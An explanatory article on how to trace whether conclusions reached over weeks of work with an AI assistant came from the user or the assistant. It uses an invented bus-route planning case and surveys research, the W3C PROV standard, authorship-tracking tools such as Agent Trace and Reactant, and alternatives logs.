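# Tracing where a conclusion came from in long work with an AI assistant

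## What it means to ask where a conclusion came from

Provenance is the documented history of what something was made from, by whom and through which steps. Art dealers trace the past owners of a painting, and scientists keep a similar record for datasets so that others can judge how far to trust them. The same question of origin arises for conclusions reached with AI assistants. Someone who works on one problem with a chatbot or an AI agent for weeks often cannot say afterwards which ideas, criteria and judgements were their own. As partial remedies, writing software can record edits, users can log the alternatives they dropped, and an assistant can give its own account of what shaped an answer. Researchers can also measure whether people's judgements shifted, and journals or employers can ask for a declaration of AI use. All of these remedies are limited because software can record where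 words came from but has no direct access to what a person's conclusion depended on.

In AI research, "data provenance" can also mean where the data behind a language model came from. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 95 publications on the origins of this data and on ways of linking a model's output back to it. That research covers the steps leading up to the model's answer, but the steps that matter to a user come afterward, when the answer enters the user's thinking and then, usually, a document with the user's name on it.

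### The bus route, an invented example

The following case is invented, including its figures.

A transport planner has three weeks to recommend what a county should do with a little-used bus route, and works on it with an AI assistant. On day 1 the planner asks how to approach the decision, and the assistant proposes judging the route by its cost per passenger. On day 3 the assistant lists four options: keep the timetable, run fewer buses, merge the route with a neighbouring one, or replace it with vans that passengers book on demand. It calls the merger impractical, and the planner drops that option. On day 9 the planner rewrites the whole case in their own words. On day 15 they open a new session and state, as their own view, that vans are the right answer, and the assistant agrees. The report sent on day 21 recommends on-demand vans.

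Suppose the bus costs 600 euros a day and carries 60 people, while the vans would cost 240 euros and carry 40. The vans are better on cost per passenger, at 6 euros against 10 for the bus, but the bus lets 20 more people travel. Which option comes out ahead depends on the measure the planner accepted on the first day, before comparing any options.

### Why the finished report does not settle it

The day-21 report is in the planner's own prose, so a program that detects AI-written text would probably pass it. *Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) points out that such programs largely measure how much of the surface text a model wrote, which is weak evidence of whose ideas the text expresses. The paper gives an example that reverses the bus route case. A reviewer reads a scientific paper closely, finds four specific flaws, and asks a model to turn her notes into a full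 review. A detector would likely flag the review, even though the flaws are the part that matters and she found them herself.

Sharma and colleagues propose a better test. Their method extracts a document's claims, deletes them step by step, and has a language model rebuild the text from what remains. It then checks whether the rebuilt text is still less predictable to the model than text the model could have produced from the task description alone. A document scores higher the more content must be deleted before this difference disappears. In trials on news articles, peer reviews and argumentative essays, the scores separated texts built on human ideas from texts a model had produced from a generic request.

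Even this method cannot recover the history of the planner's report. It estimates how far a text goes beyond what the model could have offered unaided. Cost per passenger is an obvious criterion that a model would readily suggest, so it would add little to the score no matter who thought of it. Local passenger counts would add a lot, even if the assistant had decided how to use them. The estimate is useful, but two very different three-week histories could produce the same text and so the same score.

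Tracing a conclusion therefore requires looking at the process that produced it, which is harder when the work is long. Long-horizon work addresses one question over many sessions, drafts or agent runs, so no one remembers all of it. Even the surviving transcripts may be incomplete. Bousmah (2026), in *LLMography*, analysed the AI conversations of 19 engineering students and warns that such transcripts may not show deleted messages, unshared prompts, offline edits or the use of other tools. Those conversations averaged about 24 turns, and the longest had 106. A project of several weeks can spread over many conversations of that size, with telephone calls and meetings in between.

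Rewording is a second obstacle. An assistant may proofread a paragraph, the user may revise it, and an agent with access to the file may rewrite it again. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) points out that a binary label, "human" or "AI", cannot show how these changes shaped the passage. The user's memory is also unreliable, since people misremember whether an idea was theirs or the AI's, especially when the two have taken turns.

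An assistant's suggestions can also return to it through the person it works with. A similar problem is already known in systems of several AI agents, where one agent's output can become another's input and carry its errors along. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) aims to make those errors traceable. In the bus-route case, the planner brings the assistant's suggestions back to it. The day-15 session begins with the planner stating a firm view, and an assistant with no access to the earlier sessions can't know that the view grew out of its own suggestions. Its agreement therefore looks like a second opinion, and the day-15 transcript, read by itself, is evidence that the planner had the idea first.

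### Five things an assistant can contribute

The assistant can contribute to a conclusion by supplying wording, facts, options or the criterion of judgement, or by removing options. Some of these contributions are much easier to spot later than others.

An AI's influence is clearest in wording, though it does not always appear as a copied sentence. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write about a short story, with or without an AI suggestion on the screen. Those who saw a fully formed answer wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment. Welzel and Vincent conclude that no single measure is enough, because influence can show in vocabulary, structure or tone. But these are all properties of the text, so a thorough rewrite like the planner's can weaken the signs of influence.

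A fact survives rewriting better, and a reader can check it. If the assistant supplied the 600 euros, the figure is still either right or wrong. Options are harder to check. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026), a marketing study, describes language models as "emergent choice architects" because they assemble a small set of alternatives when asked. One can inspect a shop's shelves or a search engine's ranking, but a model's list has no inventory behind it. The same seems true of the four options on day 3. No one chose them from a catalogue, so there is no fuller list to compare them with.

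The criterion is even easier to overlook because, once people accept it, they see it as part of what the question means rather than as someone's contribution. The criterion and the options are both part of what is usually called framing, which means the choice of question, criterion, categories and options within which someone reaches a conclusion. Xexéo (2026) allows for this kind of help in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, noting that a text may involve conceptual support from an AI without containing any sentences copied from it.

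An assistant can remove an option by dismissing it or by never mentioning it. The assistant called the merger impractical, and that remark is in the day-3 transcript, where anyone can find it. But it also never mentioned, say, opening the school bus to the public, and that omission left no trace. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that the usual chatbot format makes this worse, because a single answer that seems comprehensive steers users towards popular perspectives and makes the excluded ones especially hard to find. This is an argument about design rather than a measurement, but it fits the planner's situation, because a list of four options looks complete.

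Research on experts gives some support for keeping these contributions apart. Most studies of AI-assisted decisions assume that the system recommends something and the person accepts or rejects it. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, instead gave 25 physicians access to eight kinds of AI-derived information and asked them to think aloud while treating difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The kinds of information influenced their reasoning differently. Some led physicians to consider alternatives, for example, while others helped them settle on a preferred plan. A record of accepted and rejected recommendations would miss much of this influence.

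### Where the words came from and what the conclusion depended on

A conclusion depends on an input if it would probably have been different without that input. This is a claim about something that did not happen, unlike a claim about who typed what.

A conclusion's textual origin can differ from what the conclusion depends on. The planner's rewrite on day 9 removed the assistant's words, but the conclusion still depended on the assistant's criterion. If the planner, who was trained in the field, would have picked cost per passenger anyway, then the phrase came from the assistant but the conclusion did not depend on it.

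Research on tracing AI agents has found the same gap. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, sorts the links in an agent's record by their source. Some come directly from the software that runs the agent. Others are inferences that a person or a model adds afterwards, and the weakest are the agent's own statements, such as a citation it attaches to a claim. Links of dependence are always inferred. A log can establish that a component produced a message, but "never that the outcome would have differed without it". Finding that out requires rerunning the agent without the message or tracing the flow of information in some other way.

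Nobody can rerun the planner's work without the assistant's suggestion. The nearest substitute is to compare people who saw a suggestion with similar people who did not, but this gives an average for the group, so this planner's case remains a matter of judgement. The definition is also somewhat loose. Working alone, the planner might still have recommended vans, but because of a shortage of bus drivers. In that case the reasons for the recommendation depended on the assistant even though the recommendation did not, so an answer has to specify which of the two it is about.

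Dependence is not a fault in itself, and the planner may have been right to depend heavily on the assistant. Wang and colleagues separate what influences a decision from what justifies it. A tool's output can sway an agent without supporting the result, and a false item in the agent's memory can cause an action without supporting anything. Knowing where the criterion came from lets the county see that the agreement on day 15 was not much of an independent check, though it doesn't settle whether vans are a good idea.

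### What the user saw and what the user took from it

Provenance systems are built around exposure (what the user was shown) rather than uptake (what the user came to believe or use because of it). *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) observes that these systems attach their records to model calls or agent actions, not to the user's own state or assessment.

The best evidence that the difference matters is in *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written with an AI assistant and analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment, in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others had an assistant that the experimenters had set to favour one side. The median writer with an assistant accepted only 28 words of a 112-word essay. Yet the topics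 in the suggestions predicted the topics in the essays, even after the researchers controlled for the text that writers had accepted. Suggestions could also steer people who rejected them. Two interviewees who disagreed with the assistant argued against it, on the subject it had raised.

Some of that match must come from the assistant following the writer, since it built its suggestions on what the writer had already typed. This cannot easily explain the contrast between the groups, because the experimenters set each assistant's slant, and writers with a critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than those with a favourable one. The assistant was an older model with an exaggerated slant, and the essays took about four minutes to write. So the study is good evidence that writers can take more from an assistant than the text they accept, but it is a poor guide to how large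 that gap becomes over three weeks with a current assistant.

### The W3C PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for provenance, *PROV-DM* (2013), and much of the later work on AI provenance starts from it. *PROV-DM* classifies everything as an entity, an activity or an agent, and links these with a small set of relations. The first exchange of the bus-route case fits this scheme easily.

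| PROV term | Meaning | Day 1 of the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects | The planner's question; the assistant's reply |
| Activity | Something that occurs over time and acts on entities | Composing the reply |
| Agent | Something that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity | The planner, a person; the assistant, a "software agent" |
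| Usage | An activity begins to make use of an entity | Composing the reply uses the question |
| Generation | An activity finishes producing a new entity | Composing produces the reply |
| Attribution | The ascribing of an entity to an agent | The reply belongs to the assistant |
| Delegation | One agent acts for another, which keeps some of the responsibility | The assistant acts on the planner's behalf |

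A chat program could fill in most of this automatically, but Day 9 is harder. Under the conventions in W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), each revision of a document is a new entity, so the planner's rewritten case gets its own entry, attributed to the planner. It is unclear whether the record should also link that case to the assistant's reply. PROV calls such a link a derivation, which holds when one entity comes from transforming or building on another. Use alone doesn't establish derivation. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint while making the painting, but the painting does not derive from it. Derivation also requires that some influence occurred, and PROV leaves this to be determined by "unspecified means".

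This is a sensible choice for a general standard, but it means that PROV provides a way to record the answer to the planner's question, not a way to find it. An idea can be an entity in PROV, so someone could enter "cost per passenger" as an entity and link the final recommendation to it, but a person would still have to decide that the link belongs there.

In later work, Xexéo notes that PROV has no categories for kinds of help such as correction, generation or conceptual support. Bousmah adds that general provenance models do not specify how to represent rejected alternatives. Souza and colleagues extend PROV to an agent's prompts, responses and decisions, and Wang and colleagues add an explicit relation for dependence, marked as an inference. An extended record could show that the merger dropped out on day 3, but not that the school bus was missing, because nobody raised that option and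 so the record has no entity for it.

For the planner's three weeks, then, a full account would have to answer these questions:

- Who worded the recommendation? The planner did, on day 9, and edit-recording tools could show it if they were running at the time.
- Who proposed the vans? The assistant did, on day 3, in a transcript that the planner may not have kept.
- Who chose cost per passenger as the criterion? The assistant suggested it and the planner went along, possibly without noticing that there was a choice to make.
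- What did the work exclude? The merger, on the strength of one word from the assistant, and anything that never came up at all.
- Would the planner have reached the same conclusion alone? A complete record of all 21 days would still leave this open.

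## Recording which words and changes came from the assistant

An assistant's suggestion is easiest to tell apart from the user's own text before the user accepts it. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, tested an editor that shows each suggested sentence in light grey. Once the writer accepts the sentence, it turns black and looks like the rest of the draft. This temporary marking may be enough for someone writing a cover letter in one sitting, but the planner in the bus-route case needs a record that still exists three weeks later.

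Several tools now record which words and changes came from the assistant. They differ mainly in what they connect a piece of text to. The least detailed tools record only how the text entered the document, while others connect it to a conversation, a single prompt or earlier versions of the same sentence.

### Typed or pasted

The grammar checker Grammarly has a feature called Authorship that separates typed text from pasted text as the user writes. Grammarly (2024) stresses that this is not AI detection, which looks for patterns typical of AI in a finished text.

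To do more than that, the software needs access to the clipboard, which holds text the user has copied. According to Grammarly's help page *About Authorship*, it can then detect what the user last copied and where it came from, so it can distinguish a paragraph copied from ChatGPT from one copied from Wikipedia. Without access, it can only label pasted text as coming from an unknown source. Users of Google Docs and Microsoft Word also have to switch tracking on, so a planner who first wonders about the assistant's influence on day 21 would have no record to check unless tracking was already on.

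The writer gets a report with totals for typed and sourced text, the document coloured by source, and a replay of the typing and deleting from start to finish. The replay is the most useful part for tracing a conclusion because it includes text the writer later removed and the writer's prompts to AI tools. However, writers can leave the replay out when they share the report.

Several limits matter more in a long project than in a school essay. Grammarly keeps the data on one device, so if the planner starts at the office and continues on a laptop at home, the earlier text shows up as "Unknown". Clearing the browsing data for Google Docs erases the record there, and in Word the history may become unreliable after 20 pages. Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) reports that when Google's Gemini writes a draft inside Google Docs, Authorship labels the text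 "Unknown" because nobody typed or pasted it.

The same article covers a mistake that Grammarly has since fixed. Text rewritten with the company's "Humanizer" tool used to appear under "Typed by a Human", even if an AI had written the original, though a smaller label mentioned the AI rephrasing. Grammarly now puts such text under "Copied from a Source", while text with spelling and grammar corrections still counts as typed by a human. The software had already been recording the rephrasing, so the fix only changed the category. Anyone who reads just the headline percentage is relying on Grammarly's decision about how much AI help human writing can contain.

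### From a line of code to a conversation

Clipboard tracking doesn't help when an AI agent edits a file directly, as coding agents do. Programmers already have version control systems such as Git, which store successive versions of a project. Git's "blame" command shows which version last changed each line. But as the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) points out, the command can't show whether a person, an AI or both made the change.

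Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, published the draft specification *Agent Trace* in January 2026 to fill this gap. It proposes a common format that any coding tool could write and read. The record below is shortened from the specification's own example, with a description in place of the web link.

```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "timestamp": "2026-01-23",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "a1b2c3d4..." },
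  "files": [{
    "path": "src/utils/parser.ts",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "(link to the conversation)",
      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "..." },
      "ranges": [{ "start_line": 42, "end_line": 67 }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

In plain words, an AI model produced lines 42 to 67 of this file during the linked conversation, and the line numbers apply to the named revision. The contributor can be `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`. `unknown` is for code whose origin nobody can determine. `mixed` covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited, and the label alone doesn't show which happened.

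To find out where a line came from, a tool goes through three steps:

1. Run blame on the line to get the latest revision that changed it.
2. Open the trace record for that revision and file.
3. Find the range that includes the line, which leads to the conversation.

The first step, blame, finds only the latest change to a line. If a programmer later renames a variable on line 50, blame returns the renaming, and the conversation that produced the logic belongs to the revision before it. The format also allows a content hash, a short code computed from the text, so that a tool can recognise a block after someone moves it. This doesn't work if someone also edits the block, because editing changes the hash.

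A valid record can also hold much less than the example, because the revision and the link to the conversation are both optional. The specification's minimal record identifies a file and marks its first 50 lines as AI-written, but doesn't include what anyone asked the AI to do.

Cursor says the format is not meant to settle who legally owns the code, trace the training data behind a model's output, judge whether a contribution is good, or require a particular interface. The format also does not specify where tools should store the records or how they should handle operations that rewrite or merge a project's history.

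In late November 2026 the specification was still a request for comments at version 0.1.0, as it had been in January. Under Cursor's numbering rules, even a new optional field should raise the version number, so the format has probably not changed. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), a post from another maker of coding agents, already listed Cloudflare, Vercel, Google's Jules, Amp and OpenCode among the supporters in January. There is less evidence of actual use. In April, Thoughtworks saw "early signals of adoption", with support in the coding tools Cline and OpenCode and an implementation called Git AI.

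A record can link to a conversation instead of copying it. Cognition notes that conversations can be very long and that linking helps keep personal information out of the record. But if the company hosting the conversation deletes it, readers can no longer trace the work back to it.

Even a working link can lead to a conversation that doesn't show where a criterion came from. Suppose the planner had an agent write a small script to calculate the cost per passenger for each option. Agent Trace could correctly mark the script as AI-written and link it to the conversation that produced it, but that conversation would begin with the planner asking for cost per passenger. The assistant had proposed that criterion on day 1 in a different chat, which has no trace record because it produced no code.

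### From a passage to its prompt

Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallmark Effect*, built HaLLMark, a writing tool that connects a passage to the exact prompt behind it, so the reader doesn't have to search a whole conversation for the relevant exchange. The writer works in a text editor with the language model GPT-4 in a side panel. When the writer copies part of an answer into the draft, HaLLMark colours it orange to mark it as AI-written, and clicking the text shows the prompt. A timeline shows when the writer was writing and when they were prompting, and a pie chart shows the share of the text that came from the model.

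HaLLMark has a second colour, green, for text that the AI influenced but did not write. This comes closer to recording uptake than anything in Grammarly Authorship or Agent Trace, but the writer has to apply it by hand. Hoque and colleagues tried to detect influence automatically by measuring the overlap between rewritten passages and the model's answers, and by using an OpenAI classifier for AI-written text. They dropped automatic detection because the writing experts on the team did not find the results consistent or reliable enough.

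Orange text loses its colour wherever the writer edits it, and the edited part then counts as the writer's own. The study's figures for AI-written text therefore exclude any that the writers edited. Thirteen published creative writers each spent 20 minutes on a story with HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another with a plain chat panel. AI-written text made up 13.66% of the stories on average with the plain panel and 3.48% with HaLLMark. The writers marked a further 2.99% as AI-influenced. In interviews, many said the tool had made them more aware of their use of AI from the start.

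The writers kept less of the model's wording with HaLLMark, even though they sent about as many prompts, roughly nine compared with eight for the plain panel. One of them said that watching the highlights and the percentage had encouraged them to modify the machine's text. Some of the drop may therefore be rewording, which lowers the count whether or not it lowers the model's influence. The study can't separate rewording from reduced influence, and with 13 people its percentages are imprecise. But it suggests that showing people a score for AI-written text gives them a reason to paraphrase.

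### Deleted suggestions and the reader's view

HaLLMark is mainly for the person writing. *DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for readers, such as teachers and academic reviewers. It shows the writing history inside the finished text, using marks borrowed from work on paper. Masking tape covers passages an AI generated, and smudges show where it changed only the tone. Eraser crumbs open the writer's prompts. Traces of glue mark where the writer accepted an AI suggestion and later removed it.

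To support the marks, Siddiqui and colleagues' software stores the prompt and the complete original output for each stretch of AI text. It saves a new version when AI text comes in, or when the writer removes that text entirely or deletes at least ten characters from it. All other human edits stay within the current version. If the planner spent two days rewriting without touching any AI text, the software would therefore save no separate versions of that work.

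DraftMarks uses a rule of thumb to label text as human or AI. If it can match text to keystrokes, it labels the text as human. It labels everything else as AI, including text pasted from another application. It would therefore mislabel passenger counts pasted from the county's spreadsheet as AI text. It would also mislabel an AI paragraph as human text if the planner retyped it.

The stored deletions can reveal an assistant's influence on a text even when none of its words remain. In an invented classroom example from the paper, a pupil named Lavender asks an AI for an outline and then deletes it. Her teacher clicks on the glue mark, reads the outline and sees that the finished essay follows its structure. DraftMarks keeps the outline, but the teacher has to compare it with the essay and decide that the resemblance is meaningful.

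Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed seven teachers, seven academic reviewers and seven general readers, and gave each group its own view of the same record. In one of the paper's examples, only the teachers' view shows a discarded suggestion. The reviewers had asked for less detail, and one called the process information extra work. That reviewer was indifferent to AI in the writing but cared about it "in the idea phase". For Lavender's essay, the deleted outline would be the best evidence of that phase, so a view without glue marks would leave out what this reviewer most wanted to know.

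Siddiqui and colleagues also tested how well readers understand such a history. Seventy people who work with text professionally read a 600-word essay that a writer had produced with ChatGPT. Half used DraftMarks, and the others saw the essay with the AI-written sentences highlighted, next to the available chat log. On seven questions about the essay and how it was written, the DraftMarks group averaged 4.29 correct answers and the other group averaged 2.86.

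The readers with highlights and a chat log felt fairly well informed. On a seven-point scale, they gave 5.24 for having enough information about the writing process, against 5.74 in the DraftMarks group. Siddiqui and colleagues call this an "illusion of process understanding". The questions may have favoured DraftMarks somewhat, since several were about the kinds of change it displays. Even so, if the planner handed over a highlighted report and the chat transcripts, county officials could feel that they knew how the recommendation came about and still be wrong. DraftMarks helped only partly, since its users still got nearly three questions in seven wrong.

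### From one version of a sentence to the next

After three weeks, many requests may have changed a paragraph, and the most recent one explains only part of it. Explaining the rest requires the paragraph's lineage, meaning its earlier versions and the requests that led from each version to the next.

Some AI agents already save much of the data needed to trace changes. *Who Asked for This?* describes checkpoints in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which store a snapshot of the files with each user prompt. Another coding agent, aider, keeps its changes in Git and can carry out several written instructions in one run. Both let a user go back to an earlier state. But if a user asks the agent in a single prompt to correct the spelling, shorten the paragraph and add a source, the snapshots show only the combined result.

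Snapshots also have a more basic limit, which is that they don't show whether the agent edited text or replaced it. If one version contains "recieved" and the next contains "received", the agent may have corrected the word, or deleted it and written a new one. This hardly matters for a spelling mistake. It matters more if the planner had written a sentence about passengers losing their service and the next version contains a different sentence on the subject. If the agent reworded the planner's sentence, the planner's point has a continuous history, but if the agent deleted it and wrote another, the new sentence started with the agent.

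Reactant, the system that the paper presents, tries to capture this information while the agent is working. One of its examples is a proofreading request, which goes through these steps:

1. The author puts the annotation `<@proofread>` beside the sentence "We recieved report from the the editor yesterday" and starts the agent.
2. Reactant's record-keeping program, the kernel, saves the document as it stands and makes a working copy.
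3. The agent edits the copy, so that the sentence reads "We received the report from the editor yesterday".
4. The agent declares what it did. It transformed "recieved" into "received", added "the" before "report" and deleted one "the" before "editor". Each entry gives the exact position of the characters.
5. The kernel checks that the listed words are where the agent placed them, and that these changes turn the first version into the second. It then stores the request, both versions and the list, and updates the real document.

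If the real document has changed in the meantime, the kernel stops rather than overwriting it. Each annotation gets its own record, even when the agent handles several in one run. Reactant links the declared changes from one request to the next, so it can trace a word back through its earlier forms. An author can click on a word in the Replay viewer to see the request that introduced it.

The paper calls this a verified protocol, but "verified" means only that the kernel has checked that the declared changes fit the two saved versions. This check does not establish that the agent understood the request, that the new text is correct, or that "received" was a correction. The agent could have declared a deletion and an addition instead, and that list would also have passed the checks the paper describes. The extra information therefore comes from the agent's own statement, the kind of evidence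 that Wang and colleagues rank lowest in their survey of agent records. A statement made during the edit is probably still better than a guess made weeks later from two saved versions.

If Reactant's kernel finds that a document has changed since the last recorded version, it stores the change as an "unbound interval", meaning that the change happened outside Reactant and no recorded request explains it. Because Reactant does not monitor keystrokes, the label is the same whether the author typed for an hour or pasted in three paragraphs from a chatbot.

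Such gaps were common even in the history of the paper's own introduction, which was partly written with Reactant. Of the 62 saved states in that history, one is the starting text, 38 came from Reactant requests, and 23, more than a third, were unbound, with no request behind them.

The rest of that history shows how lineage can reveal the order in which an argument and its support were added. One passage in the introduction argues that authors should be able to keep their preferred editor, and connects this to earlier findings on faster editing. The argument came first, in a request to write about three advantages of the system. A later request added a supporting citation, another replaced it with the original paper on the same system, and a fourth was about how the point "aligns with prior findings". Someone who read only the finished paragraph might suppose that the findings had led to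 the argument. The actual order does not make the argument wrong, and many people write that way, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the conclusion rested on.

Three colleagues, all experienced academic writers, used Reactant for over four months. Each reported at least 100 recorded requests across three or more projects. One traced a puzzling passage in a paper written with a student to an instruction that had been too vague, and found that the agent had also changed another file. The same researcher could tell apart their own writing, text an AI had proofread and text it had generated. Another often switched between agents because of usage limits or differences in ability, and valued having a single history across them. The third usually asked an agent to search the records and explain why a sentence had ended up as it did, then checked the answer in Replay.

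These accounts come from people the developer's lab invited, mostly through informal conversations, and *Who Asked for This?* presents them as examples of use rather than an evaluation. They make it plausible that a lineage record stays useful over months of real work, but they offer no evidence on how often it leads people to the right explanation.

### The bus-route report on days 9 and 21

On day 9 the planner deletes the assistant's draft and types out the case in new words. The table shows what each tool would have on record afterwards, assuming it had been running since day 1 and that Agent Trace, which is meant for code, were applied to prose.

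| Tool | Status of the new text | What could still lead back to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Grammarly Authorship | Typed by a human | The replay, if the planner stayed on one device and shares it |
| Agent Trace | Human lines in a new revision | Records attached to earlier revisions |
| HaLLMark | The planner's own, with no orange left | The prompt history, and green marks if the planner adds them |
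| DraftMarks | Human | The deleted AI text, in a view that shows glue marks |
| Reactant | An unbound interval | The saved version from before the rewrite, with its requests |

By day 21, the first three tools and DraftMarks would show the report as almost entirely human writing. That would be accurate about who typed it, but retyping removed only the mark showing which text came from the assistant. The recommendation still depends on the assistant's criterion as much as before.

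Discussions of this weakness usually concern cheating. The Modern Language Association task force's *What is process tracking and how is it used* (2024) notes that students could retype AI text, spend some time in the document and insert a few edits. Tech & Learning's review *Grammarly Authorship* adds that the hours of recorded typing might then serve as false evidence that the student wrote the work. Both expect the extra effort to deter some people, and it may well.

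But the planner has done nothing dishonest. They rewrote the case to make sure they understood it and could defend it, which many supervisors would recommend. Better detection of retyped text wouldn't help either, because the planner's sentences are new.

The older versions still have some value. Someone with the full history could search for "cost per passenger" and find it in the assistant's answer on day 1 and then in the planner's text on day 9. That would show that the assistant used the phrase first, but not whether the planner already had the measure in mind. The search would miss the same criterion if the planner had written it as "what each journey costs the county".

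The history would also have to include the day-1 conversation, which took place in a chat window before there was any draft. In Reactant, such a conversation can take place inside the document, where the author asks a question and the agent writes its answer underneath. Once they have settled the matter, another annotation applies the agreed changes and removes the discussion from the document, but the discussion stays in the history. If the planner had worked like this, the assistant's proposal of the criterion and the text of the report would at least be in one record. That record would still have no declared link between the proposal and the sentences typed on day 9, because Reactant does not record where an unbound change came from.

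A history this complete exposes the writer's false starts, deleted passages and every clumsy prompt. The MLA task force asks whether collecting such data amounts to surveillance. One writer who tried HaLLMark worried that readers would nitpick their work if they could see everything. A planner may likewise worry about sending three weeks of drafts to the county and prefer to share only the coloured final text, though that would reveal the least about the criterion.

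Even the full edit history would contain little about the merger with the neighbouring route. The assistant dismissed the merger on day 3 and the planner never wrote it into a draft, so there is no deleted passage to recover.

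## Keeping the alternatives that were dropped

An assistant can exclude an option without changing a word of the draft. Besides dismissing an option, as with the merger, or never mentioning it, as with opening the school bus to the public, it can place one at the end of a long answer, where the user may hardly look at it. The transcript then contains the option, but nothing in it shows whether the user gave it any thought. (The vans came last on day 3 and still won, so a low place on the list is a disadvantage at most.)

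Programmers lose track of alternatives too. When a developer saves a change to a project, the version history keeps the changed lines, but usually not the other approaches the developer considered or the reasons for rejecting them. *Lore* (2026) calls this lost information the "Decision Shadow". An alternatives log is meant to keep it by recording the options raised, who raised them, and who dropped them and why. Designers have been trying to keep such records since about 1970.

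### Issues, options and criteria

Werner Kunz and the planning theorist Horst Rittel devised issue-based information systems (IBIS) for group decisions. Participants write each issue as a question, add possible answers, called positions, and attach arguments for or against each position. Issues, positions and arguments are separate, linked items, so a rejected position stays in the record with the arguments against it.

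In *Design Rationale*, a 2006 conference paper, Horner and Atwood connect IBIS to Rittel's view that planning problems have no definitive formulation. People can describe the same problem in different ways, and the description they choose shapes the solution they find. In the bus-route case, "How should we judge the options?" could have been a separate issue, with cost per passenger as one of several positions.

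Allan MacLean and colleagues later proposed a notation called questions, options and criteria, or QOC, which gives the criterion a fixed place. Day 3 would look like this:

```
Question:  What should the county do with the route?
Options:   keep the timetable / run fewer buses /
           merge with a neighbouring route / on-demand vans
Criteria:  cost per passenger
```

Seeing only one entry under "Criteria", the planner might have wondered whether to add another, such as the number of people who can travel. But QOC sets out the logic of a design rather than the history of how people arrived at it, so anyone tracing a conclusion also needs names and dates.

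### Why people stopped filling in the records

Horner and Atwood ask why papers describing systems for recording design reasons far outnumber papers reporting success with them. Part of their answer is that designers do the extra work, while most of the benefit goes to other people later. Recording also interrupts the work. Designers see little need to record their reasons when a problem is familiar, and an unfamiliar problem leaves them little attention for recording. Some deliberately leave out reasons that others could use against them. Readers may not find what they need even in a diligent record. In one study that Horner and Atwood cite, the documentation contained answers to only 41% of the questions about reasons raised in design evaluation meetings.

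*A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale* (Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues, 2008) suggests that software designers record rejected options less often than they record reasons in general. Of the 81 designers and architects surveyed, about 80% often or always compared alternative designs, but only 43% often or always documented discarded decisions, and 36% seldom or never did. Respondents were also much more likely to write down a design's benefits than its weaknesses. When asked why they did not document their reasons, 60.5% chose lack of time or budget and 42% a lack of standards, while only about 10% thought the practice was not useful. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and relied on self-reports, so these percentages are a rough guide.

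AI agents give people a new reason to keep such records. An agent starting a fresh session has no access to last week's decisions unless someone supplies them, so the person who writes the log may benefit from it the next day. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that research software include a file listing each important decision with its context, the alternatives considered and the consequences. In a small test with eight programming tasks, *Context-Augmented Code Generation* (2026) compared a coding agent that had only the existing code with one that could also look up the team's recorded decisions. The second agent followed those decisions 49 percentage points more often. It also had a written specification and could ask for guidance as it worked, so the records may explain only part of the difference.

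This incentive mostly favours recording what the team decided, because an agent can follow the decision to use vans without knowing that anyone considered a merger.

### An assistant as record keeper

The assistant could write the log itself, which would remove most of the work. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the reasons five language models produced for 100 software decisions with those human experts had given. Depending on the prompting method, the models covered 63% to 72% of the experts' arguments, but only about 27% of the models' arguments matched any the experts had given. Zhou and colleagues rated most of the others as helpful, and only 1.6% to 3.2% as potentially misleading.

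A helpful argument that the experts missed is useful to someone choosing a design, but it is an error in a history of the decision because it wasn't one of the actual reasons. The models were of the GPT-4 generation or older, and current ones would probably give better arguments. That wouldn't fix the problem, and more convincing invented reasons are harder to spot.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) warns about systems that learn the decision first and then write reasons for it. If the planner asked for a log on day 21, the assistant would already know the decision too. It could write a sensible argument against the merger, perhaps about driver shifts or the length of the combined route, that nobody had made on day 3.

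Writing the log on day 3 avoids hindsight, but the assistant would still describe the decision using its own list of options and its own criterion. It might also record "impractical" as a fact about the merger rather than as its own opinion. It would be safer for software to copy the relevant messages, with their dates, and for the planner to fill in the reason and the criterion. The planner would then have to do some of the work that put people off, but only for decisions that rule out an option.

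### The alternatives log for day 3

A usable log needs six fields. The table shows them filled in for the end of day 3 of the invented case. The entries about evidence are new to the case.

| Field | The merger | The three remaining options |
|---|---|---|
| Option | Merge the route with a neighbouring one | Keep the timetable; run fewer buses; on-demand vans |
| Raised by, and when | Assistant, day 3 | Assistant, day 3 |
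| Dropped by, and when | Planner, day 3, on the assistant's advice | Still open |
| Stated reason | "Impractical" | None |
| Evidence seen | None | None yet |
| Criterion in force | Cost per passenger, proposed by the assistant on day 1 | The same |

The criterion was cost per passenger, but the merger column shows that the planner dropped the merger as impractical, with no evidence, and that nobody worked out what it would cost. This mismatch is easy to miss in a chat. Having to write "None" under "Evidence seen" might have prompted the planner to ask what was impractical about the merger. A colleague who reads the log later can at least ask for the missing cost figure.

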